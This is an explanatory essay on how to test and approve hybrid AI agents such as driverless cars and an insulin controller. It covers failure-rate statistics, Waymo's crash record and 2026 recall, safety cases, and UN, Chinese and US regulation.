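Suppose the agent fails half the time in one scenario out of ten and never fails in the rest. Then B is 0.0225 and W is 0.025. If building a scenario takes 50 minutes and a run takes two, the formula gives about five repeats. With 100 hours to spend, the choices compare as follows:

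| Repeats per scenario | Scenarios | Standard error of the failure rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 100 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 67 | 1.9 |

If a program generates scenarios in negligible time, one run in each is best.

Repeating the same scenario matters more when the claim is about every scenario and not the average. Even after ten safe answers to the same prompt, the failure rate on that prompt could still be as high as 26%. A sensible plan is to run many scenarios once and then repeat the ones that came closest to failing. Those extra runs must stay out of the overall average.

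### Ways to need fewer tests

Besides importance sampling, a developer can use evidence from outside the test. Each way of doing so depends on an assumption that the developer can't check with the test.

Conservative Bayesian inference counts what the developer already has reason to believe, for instance from proofs about the guard. Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied it to road testing in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). The developer doesn't have to give a probability for every possible failure rate. One statement is enough, such as "we are 90% sure that the failure rate is at most a tenth of the limit". The method then assumes the least favourable case that fits the statement. It puts the 90% at exactly a tenth of the limit and the other 10% just above the limit, where a bad agent is hardest to expose. After n runs without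 a failure, the probability that the agent is within the limit p is at least:

0.9 × (1 − p/10)ⁿ / [0.9 × (1 − p/10)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − p)ⁿ]

For a limit of one in 1,000, this method reaches 95% confidence after about 830 runs instead of 2,995. The saving depends heavily on the developer being 90% sure before testing. A developer who was only 50% sure would need about 3,270 runs, more than the basic formula requires, and one who was 95% sure would need none. An assessor should therefore ask for the evidence behind the belief before looking at the number of runs. For a new pairing of a policy and a language model, it is hard to see what evidence would justify 90%.

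Near misses are more common than crashes, so using them to estimate the crash rate takes fewer runs. If an agent has 100 near misses for every crash, about 3,000 runs without a near miss would support a claim of less than one crash in 100,000 runs. This assumes that the ratio is known and stays the same. Ratios taken from human drivers can differ greatly from an agent's. In Waymo's published crash data, about 6% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers involve a serious injury or a death, compared with under 2% of Waymo's own. Multiplying Waymo's injury crashes by the human ratio would have predicted about ten serious crashes, but there were three.

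Here the error was on the cautious side, but it could also be on the unsafe side. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian doesn't brake hard or swerve, so its log shows ordinary driving until impact.

Simulation makes runs cheap. Waymo puts its own simulated driving in the tens of billions of miles. But the real failure rate can exceed the simulated one by as much as the simulator misses:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + share of cases that pass in simulation and fail in reality

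Three million simulated runs without a failure would bound the first term at one in a million. Only matched cases provide evidence on the second term. If 300 of them include no missed failure, the second term, and therefore the sum, could still be about 1%. Developers who want to claim a low rate from simulation should spend more on matched cases than most now do.

### What Waymo's fleet has shown

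Driverless taxis are the only use of hybrid agents with enough real-world exposure for these formulas to support a conclusion. On 24 September 2026, Waymo extended its safety figures to the end of June, when its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

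Waymo shows its confidence intervals in charts. Those below come from the crash counts that its figures imply, with a standard calculation for rare events that treats the human rate as known:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82 | 79 to 85 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82 | 77 to 85 |
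| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95 | 85 to 99 |

The figures for single cities need more care. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the 8.6 million miles Waymo drove there. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have had a 15% chance of having no serious crashes there. Luck does not plausibly explain the reduction in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten.

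Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found a smaller but still large difference in *Rise of the machines*, an outside study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) that covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the companies' crash reports and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in driverless operation. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), that is 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The same calculation as above gives an interval of roughly 60% to 76% for the 68% reduction.

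The results vary widely by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives crash reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and a 4% increase in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles. For San Francisco, Waymo's comparison shows 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have higher human crash rates.

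Both sources show that rear-end crashes remain. Among crash types with a clear result, Waymo's reduction was smallest for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 injury crashes against 169 expected, compared with 15 against 404 at intersections. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types across all companies, which requires no mileage data. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were the striking vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, with an interval of 5 to 23, while human drivers struck and were struck equally often.

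### Disputes over the human baseline

Human drivers report a smaller share of their crashes than companies do. IIHS estimates that about half of all human crashes and a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers.

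Empty cars are a harder problem, because they have no passengers to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. Among crashes above a set severity, 28% of those with driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82%. This is a good answer for crashes in general, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction in injuries comes from empty seats.

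The most public dispute was over which drivers to compare Waymo with. In July 2026, a research programme at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans published *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, which put Waymo's rate of serious and fatal crashes at 1.5 times that of New York's taxis and ride-hail cars. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, traced a third of the statistical case to one crash in San Francisco. A Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light and killed a person in one of them, and that car then bumped an empty Waymo. The ratio was based on so few crashes that leaving this one out would lower it from 1.5 to 1.0, if each crash counted equally.

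The researchers withdrew the report, citing discrepancies in the city's data on for-hire vehicles, according to Gothamist. *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026) describes a revised version that found 62% fewer injury crashes and 87% fewer serious or fatal ones for Waymo. Correcting the analysis reversed the result without any new driving, which shows the risk in any ratio that depends on matching two agencies' definitions. The report also compared Waymo's driving in other cities with driving in New York, so it can't establish how Waymo's cars would perform in New York.

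Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that the average driver is too low a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo has used a model of a sober and attentive driver in other research, but says that nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so it can't compute their crash rate. It does cite a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found that injury claims for its cars were 92% lower than for all cars and 90% lower than for recent models, which have better safety equipment. The age of the vehicles therefore explains little of the difference.

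In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) argued in January, before the IIHS study appeared, that we did not know the answer. It is now hard to doubt that Waymo's fleet has a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers on the streets it has driven. The doubt remains for other companies. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out that they don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

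### What the miles can settle

The fleet data are enough to show that Waymo has fewer injury crashes and airbag crashes than average human drivers in these cities, since no correction discussed above is nearly large enough to explain the difference. They also show that Waymo has fewer serious crashes, although the size of that reduction is less certain because it has had only three.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles don't establish whether its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure assumes no deaths. The San Francisco crash would count against Waymo under its own rules, which include any crash in which another vehicle touches its car in traffic. With one death, the formula requires about 435 million miles. The national death rate used in the formula is also a poor match for city streets. Waymo says it has too few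 miles to test fatal crashes separately.

The miles also provide little evidence about the language model's part in the driving. Its hints matter most in rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle or an officer's hand signals. If one such scene came up every million miles, the whole record would contain about 271. Even if the car had handled every one correctly, its failure rate in such scenes could still be 1.1%. The record also includes almost no snow, so it can't support a claim about driving in snow.

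### After an update

All these calculations assume that the agent stays the same, but developers keep changing it. Waymo combines the miles from every software and hardware version it has run without a human driver. It says it does this because recent miles make up most of the total and dividing the record by version would leave too few crashes in each part. Researchers have long pooled data this way to judge safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

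Pooling data across versions can show whether the programme as a whole has prevented crashes, but it can hide a bad release. Suppose earlier versions drove 250 million miles with 0.01 serious crashes per million, and a new version then drove 20 million miles at the human rate of 0.21 per million. The pooled record would contain about 6.7 serious crashes, against 57 expected at the human rate. The company could truthfully report an 88% reduction, although its current cars were no safer than human drivers.

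If the new version is judged only on its own miles, it would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it is no worse than human drivers, and a fleet may receive its next update before then. Less severe crashes give an earlier warning. If a release doubled Waymo's injury crashes, 20 million miles would produce about 27 instead of 13, which the company would probably notice. A doubling of serious crashes would be harder to notice, because it would add only about one every 90 million miles.

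A developer can also carry over part of the old evidence by running both versions on the same cases. The reasoning is the same as for simulation:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of cases that the old version passes and the new one fails

If both versions run the same 3 million varied cases and the new one fails none that the old one passed, the update has added less than about one failure per million cases. This comparison works well for a small fix. But after a change of language model, the agent may act differently in a large share of cases, and someone has to judge whether each difference is harmless. The cases must also be closed-loop, or the comparison will miss errors that build up.

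Small doubts about each update add up. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that the original release met its limit and, for each later update, 99% sure that it made nothing worse. After ten updates, the guaranteed confidence that the system still meets its limit has fallen to 85%, unless new driving or tests have restored it.

Waymo's main reply is that the fleet record is evidence about its release process, which evaluates every new version against set criteria before it carries passengers. If the process has produced safe versions so far, the next one will probably be safe too. This is reasonable, but it makes the release the unit of testing, as the patient was in the insulin trial, so more miles on one version can't make up for having few versions. A company with 50 releases, none of them bad, could claim with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of its releases are bad. Even that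 claim would require each release to have driven far enough for a bad one to show.

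## What must be shown before release, and to whom?

A proof, a simulated trial and a record of road miles each support a different claim about an agent. None of them alone shows that the agent is safe enough to release, so someone has to argue that together they do. Engineers call this written argument and its evidence a safety case. In June 2026 a United Nations forum voted to make safety cases central to the approval of driverless cars.

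### A safety case for the insulin controller

According to the vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023), a safety case needs evidence from safety analysis and testing, evidence about the developer's management, and an argument for why this evidence is enough. Engineers usually start with one top claim, break it into smaller claims and support each with evidence.

The insulin controller that Lops and colleagues tested makes a good example because its parts exchange only a few numbers. The top claim might be: *among adults who announce their meals, no patient spends 4% or more of the day below 70 mg/dL.* Five smaller claims could support it:

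| Subject | Claim | Evidence | Challenge that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | It never proposes more than 0.05 units per minute when glucose is below 110 mg/dL | A proof that covers every permitted input | The pump runs a retrained network that nobody has verified |
| Language model | Its dose stays within clinicians' limits for every possible input | A recorded answer to each of about 270,000 inputs | The model changes after the recording |
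| Combination | It never adds insulin that takes glucose below range | 720 pairs of simulated runs that start with insulin still active | One pair in which glucose falls below range only with the hybrid |
| Guard | It commands zero insulin at the first step after a reading below 90 mg/dL | A test from every possible previous delivery rate | The limit on changes overrides the stop rule |
| Simulator | Virtual patients have low glucose in the same situations as real ones | Matched records from real patients | A real patient falls below range where the virtual one did not |

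Lops and colleagues did not collect this evidence, but their trial already contains a counterexample to the top claim. The claim covers every patient, and adult005 spent 11.3% of the time below range, so the claim is false whatever the average. The developer could change the controller or narrow the claim to exclude such patients, but narrowing it would work only if a doctor could recognise them before treatment.

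A safety case can also fail because a claim is missing. The table has no claim about the glucose sensor. If the sensor reads 100 when the patient's true glucose is 65, the guard lets the pump keep running, and every claim about the policy, the language model and the guard is still true. A reviewer should therefore ask what else would have to be true for the top claim to follow.

Doubts add up across the five claims, as they do across updates. If a developer is 95% sure of each claim, their confidence that all five hold could be as low as 75%. To be 95% sure of all five even in the worst case, they need to be 99% sure of each.

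The language model's row would be much harder to fill for a household robot's planner. The developer should then claim as little as possible about the model and more about the guard, so the guard's row would need much stronger evidence.

HORIBA MIRA proposes a system safety case from the manufacturer and a deployment safety case from the operator. Many hybrid agents also depend on a third company for their language model. A British paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a register of UN working documents, considers a similar problem for suppliers of complete driving systems. Approving these systems separately would avoid repeated assessments, but a supplier might withhold information, and legal responsibility could be unclear. A developer who can't obtain evidence from the model's supplier has to assume the model might give any answer.

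### The standards behind such cases

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, lists topics that a safety case must cover but sets no minimum performance levels. It also requires an independent assessment, and indicators that would show after release if a claim in the safety case was wrong.

The University of York's 2021 AMLAS method covers a single trained component. Its six stages are defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. York researchers followed it with SACE, which covers a whole autonomous system in its surroundings, and AMLAS-RL, which covers policies trained by reinforcement learning.

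AMLAS-RL suits the learned policy and SACE suits the complete machine, but neither fits the language model as well. Under AMLAS, developers work out from the hazards what the training data should contain, then check that it does. A team that licenses a general-purpose model can't do this, because another company chose the data. UL 4600 covers machine learning in general but has no specific test for a changed prompt or a late answer. York's 2025 BIG argument extends safety cases to general-purpose AI, but it only structures the reasoning and doesn't set a pass mark for a planner.

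*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* proposes 12 criteria for deciding whether a driving system is ready for release. They include predicted collision risk, the treatment of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and "impeded progress", which should reveal whether a car stays safe by blocking traffic. The criteria apply to any technology, so a developer still has to decide what each one requires of a language model.

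### What the UN rules require

The UN forum adopted two documents on 24 June 2026, Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) sets out what they require, based on an account from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum:

- **Safety standard:** the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver and pose no unreasonable risk.
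- **Tests:** the manufacturer must provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and show that its test environments are credible. (The ISO/PAS 34506 standard can help with this.)
- **Audit:** the manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, meaning a set of procedures and responsibilities that covers the driving system's whole life.
- **Monitoring:** the manufacturer must keep measuring and reporting performance after release, and each vehicle must record safety data.

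The UN Regulation on automated driving systems and GTR 26 differ in legal force. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, and that these countries recognise each other's approvals. Under the Regulation, a government approval authority reviews the safety case. GTR 26 is a template for a wider group of countries that includes the United States, China and Canada, and it binds manufacturers only once a country writes it into national law.

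A formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the Regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. This is later than UN News forecast, as it expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the safety standard of a "competent and careful" driver as a general concept. It lets manufacturers explain how they apply the concept and doesn't presume that any one approach is better. The dispute over Waymo and New York's taxis showed how much the choice of comparison can matter. An assessor should ask for the human baseline before seeing the results, so that the manufacturer can't choose one afterwards that favours its system.

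The rules make no special provision for language models. Siddartha Khastgir, in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), describes them as technology neutral. This keeps the rules from going out of date quickly, but it leaves assessors without specific guidance. In October 2026, Japan asked the responsible UN group to consider systems in which one AI model does the entire driving task. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, Japan's paper warns that assessors have limited insight into such a model's decisions and that its behaviour can be hard to reproduce. Accident investigators may also struggle to find a cause. The group's list of unfinished work includes these systems and how large an update can be before it needs fresh approval. Its proposals are due by January 2029.

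### China and the United States

China announced its first mandatory safety standard for highly automated cars in August 2026. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) reports that the standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 and requires these cars to be as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver. If a car relies on its driver to take over and the driver doesn't respond, the car must perform a manoeuvre that minimises risk. China's representative told the UN group in January that the national rules would build on the draft GTR and add more detail, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

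The United States is planning a different kind of rule, which would define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars and include tests to measure them. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), described the plan to Bloomberg in July 2026. He wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle passes. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), which carries the interview, officials want the requirements in place before the president's term ends in January 2029.

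| Rule | Safety standard | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | At least a competent and careful human driver | Countries can object until the end of January 2027 |
| GTR 26 | The same | Adopted, but needs national law |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No unreasonable risk | In force |
| Chinese standard | A qualified and attentive human driver | Takes effect on 1 July 2027 |
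| Planned US rule | Measured driving skills | Not yet drafted in public |

A fixed test is easier to enforce than a safety case, because the result doesn't depend on how well the manufacturer argues. But a manufacturer can train an agent on a published test until it passes, without making it safer in situations the test leaves out. A safety case can cover those situations if the manufacturer is candid and the assessor is skilled enough to find gaps. Regulators could use both, and pick some of the test scenes at random after the manufacturer submits its safety case.

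NHTSA is also taking part in the work on GTR 26. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that countries in the agreement should start the process of adopting some or all of a new GTR, or give notice of why they can't. Separately, the agency is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and driving through roadworks. Comments are open until July 2027.

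### Aircraft and medical devices

Aviation regulators have moved more cautiously on learned systems. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The guidance covers supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it learns from unlabelled ones. It leaves reinforcement learning for a later stage, so it does not cover many learned policies. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal rules that build on the guidance.

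Medical regulation has more developed rules for updates. Since 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a plan for future changes together with the device. Under FDA guidance finalized in December 2024, the plan describes each change, how the manufacturer will make and test it, and its likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

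An insulin controller's plan could allow the developer to retrain the policy on new data if every virtual patient still meets the limit for low glucose. Permission to "replace the language model with a better one" would not suit such a plan, because nobody can assess the risks of an unknown model in advance. The plan could instead name a specific replacement and the tests it must pass. The UN vehicle group could use a similar approach for updates. A Dutch proposal from October 2026 would go further, using audits of how a company manages its AI to avoid fresh approval for each model update. That would save time, but a well-run company can still release a bad model.

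### Does approval move the testing onto public roads?

The EU has approved driverless vehicles under its own law since 2022. According to the preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), their driving systems are too complex to assess with performance tests alone. Manufacturers must therefore also document that their systems are free of unreasonable risk.

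In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) argues that this approval process never resolves the uncertainty about how such vehicles will behave. The law limits where they may drive, requires tests of the whole system's behaviour instead of the workings of its parts, and relies on road tests and monitoring after sale. In Eriksson's view, this removes the boundary between testing and use, and makes members of the public subjects in a continuing experiment.

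The statistics of rare failures support the first part of this argument, because no company can drive the hundreds of millions of miles needed to measure a death rate before release. The FIA, a motoring federation, makes a similar point in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). It welcomes the UN rules but regards them as the start of an evolving framework, not as "definitive validation".

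The usual reply is that some evidence can come only from real use, so the responsible course is to release a system in stages and monitor it closely. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz et al., 2024) describes Waymo's process as an example. Before release, Waymo treats its safety criteria as predictions. After release, it compares them with what happens on the road and revises both the system and the process.

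Drug regulators also monitor medicines after approval, but a cyclist next to a driverless car has not consented to the risk as people in a drug trial have. The reply therefore justifies exposing the public only to risks that developers could not have studied any other way. A recall in spring 2026 shows how hard that condition can be to meet.

### Thirteen cars in closed lanes

In April and May 2026, 13 driverless Waymo cars drove into construction zones on American freeways. The company later recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles, all those able to drive on freeways without a human driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account:

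| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A car passes ramp-closure signs and enters a planned construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more cars do the same |
| 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee begins a review, which leads to limits on freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | The committee meets and limits freeway driving again |
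| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 16 June | Waymo starts to update the software |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
| 29 June | All vehicles capable of driverless operation have the update |

Waymo gives two causes. The cars sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second is a fault in how the system weighs one danger against another, so testing the car's response to each danger separately could have missed it. Waymo does not state in the filing whether the vision-language model played a part.

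The filing also doesn't describe Waymo's tests before release, so outsiders can't tell whether the company left out such closures or tested them in a form the cars could handle. Either way, the software reached the road despite the tests. Waymo first responded by limiting freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognize closures, but a month later seven cars entered closed lanes in another region. The filing doesn't make clear whether the first limits had ended by then or had never applied there.

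The recall supports Eriksson's description, because the failure was discovered on public roads. It doesn't show whether European approval would have caught the failure, since the United States has no such process. It also weakens the reply that only real use could have supplied the evidence. Signs, cones and closed ramps are common on roads, and Waymo could have staged them on a track or in simulation. Combining five kinds of closure, four types of location and three kinds of light, with and without another hazard nearby, gives only 120 scenes.

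Real use did show which of many possible failures were happening, and monitoring allowed Waymo to limit freeway driving one day after the May events. Because Waymo owns all the cars, it could update them in two weeks without waiting for customers. The filing mentions no collisions, so counting crashes alone would not have revealed the failures.

Releasing the software to a small part of the fleet first would have limited the exposure. If only a random 5% of the cars had been on freeways on 18 May, the expected number of entries would have fallen from seven to about 0.35, with a 70% chance of seeing none that day (0.95⁷). A small first stage protects more people but takes longer to reveal a fault. Staged release also offers less protection against changes in the roads than against changes in the software, because new roadworks can appear after every stage is complete.

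The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and the help remote staff can give. The filing gives no test results for the update, although they would be the main evidence that it was safe to return to the freeways.

A letter from NHTSA (2026) confirms that Waymo narrowed the operating domain before it had a software fix. It did the same in another recall that spring, with an interim remedy that included tighter weather limits, according to a separate NHTSA letter. Developers should prepare such limits before release and test that the whole fleet obeys them. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures to the UN rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs. One reason to support this is that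 seven cars made the same kind of mistake on one day.

### What should trigger new tests

A safety case makes it easier to decide what to test again, because each piece of evidence belongs to a claim. For the insulin controller, the main changes would have these effects:

| Change | Claims that need new evidence | Claims that keep their evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New language model, settings or prompt | Language model, combination | Policy, guard, simulator |
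| Retrained policy | Policy, combination | Language model, guard, simulator |
| New fusion rule | Combination | Policy, language model, guard, simulator |
| New guard rule | Guard, combination | Policy, language model, simulator |
| Use by adolescents as well as adults | Language model, combination, simulator | Policy, guard |

The combined agent needs new evidence after every change, so developers should automate its tests first. A changed prompt requires the same tests as a new model because a few words can alter the answers to any input. Repeating the tests means recording every answer again for the insulin adviser, and comparing the old and new versions case by case for a planner with open-ended inputs.

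A developer who widens the operating domain has to do a new hazard analysis before running any new tests. For example, if the domain expands from adults to adolescents, the new users may exercise or skip meals without warning, and a test set written for adults may contain neither. The developer then has to check the simulator against real adolescents and begin with a small supervised trial, even if the software is unchanged.

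Some changes happen without a decision by the developer. The supplier of a hosted language model may update it without notice, so the developer should send it the same few hundred prompts every day and investigate if more answers than usual change from one day to the next. Users may start to phrase requests differently, or a city may introduce a new kind of road sign. Comparing recent inputs with those in the test set can reveal either change.

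Before release, the developer should also set rules for which events in use will trigger tests. If the safety case rules out an event, such as driving into a closed lane, one occurrence should be enough to trigger them. Waymo's committee began its review nine days after the first Phoenix event and one day after the next five. A rule that stopped freeway driving after a single entry into a closed lane might have prevented those five.

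For events that should happen occasionally according to the safety case, the trigger can be a number. Suppose a developer predicts two guard interventions per 1,000 trips. If the prediction is right and the interventions are independent, only about one in 60 batches of 1,000 trips will have six or more, so six is a reasonable point at which to pause and investigate.

What developers choose to count affects what monitoring can find. A European Commission paper from October 2026 tested early-warning measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where guessing scores 0.5. But a car alone in a closed lane has no vehicle ahead, so this measure could miss that hazard. Developers also need a count for each hazard in their own analysis.

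After an incident, the new tests should cover the whole class of failure. A test set built only from the Phoenix events would have contained ramp-closure signs but might not have included the cones that the Bay Area cars drove between a month later. The people who decide when service can resume should see the new test results first, and they should not be responsible for meeting the release date.
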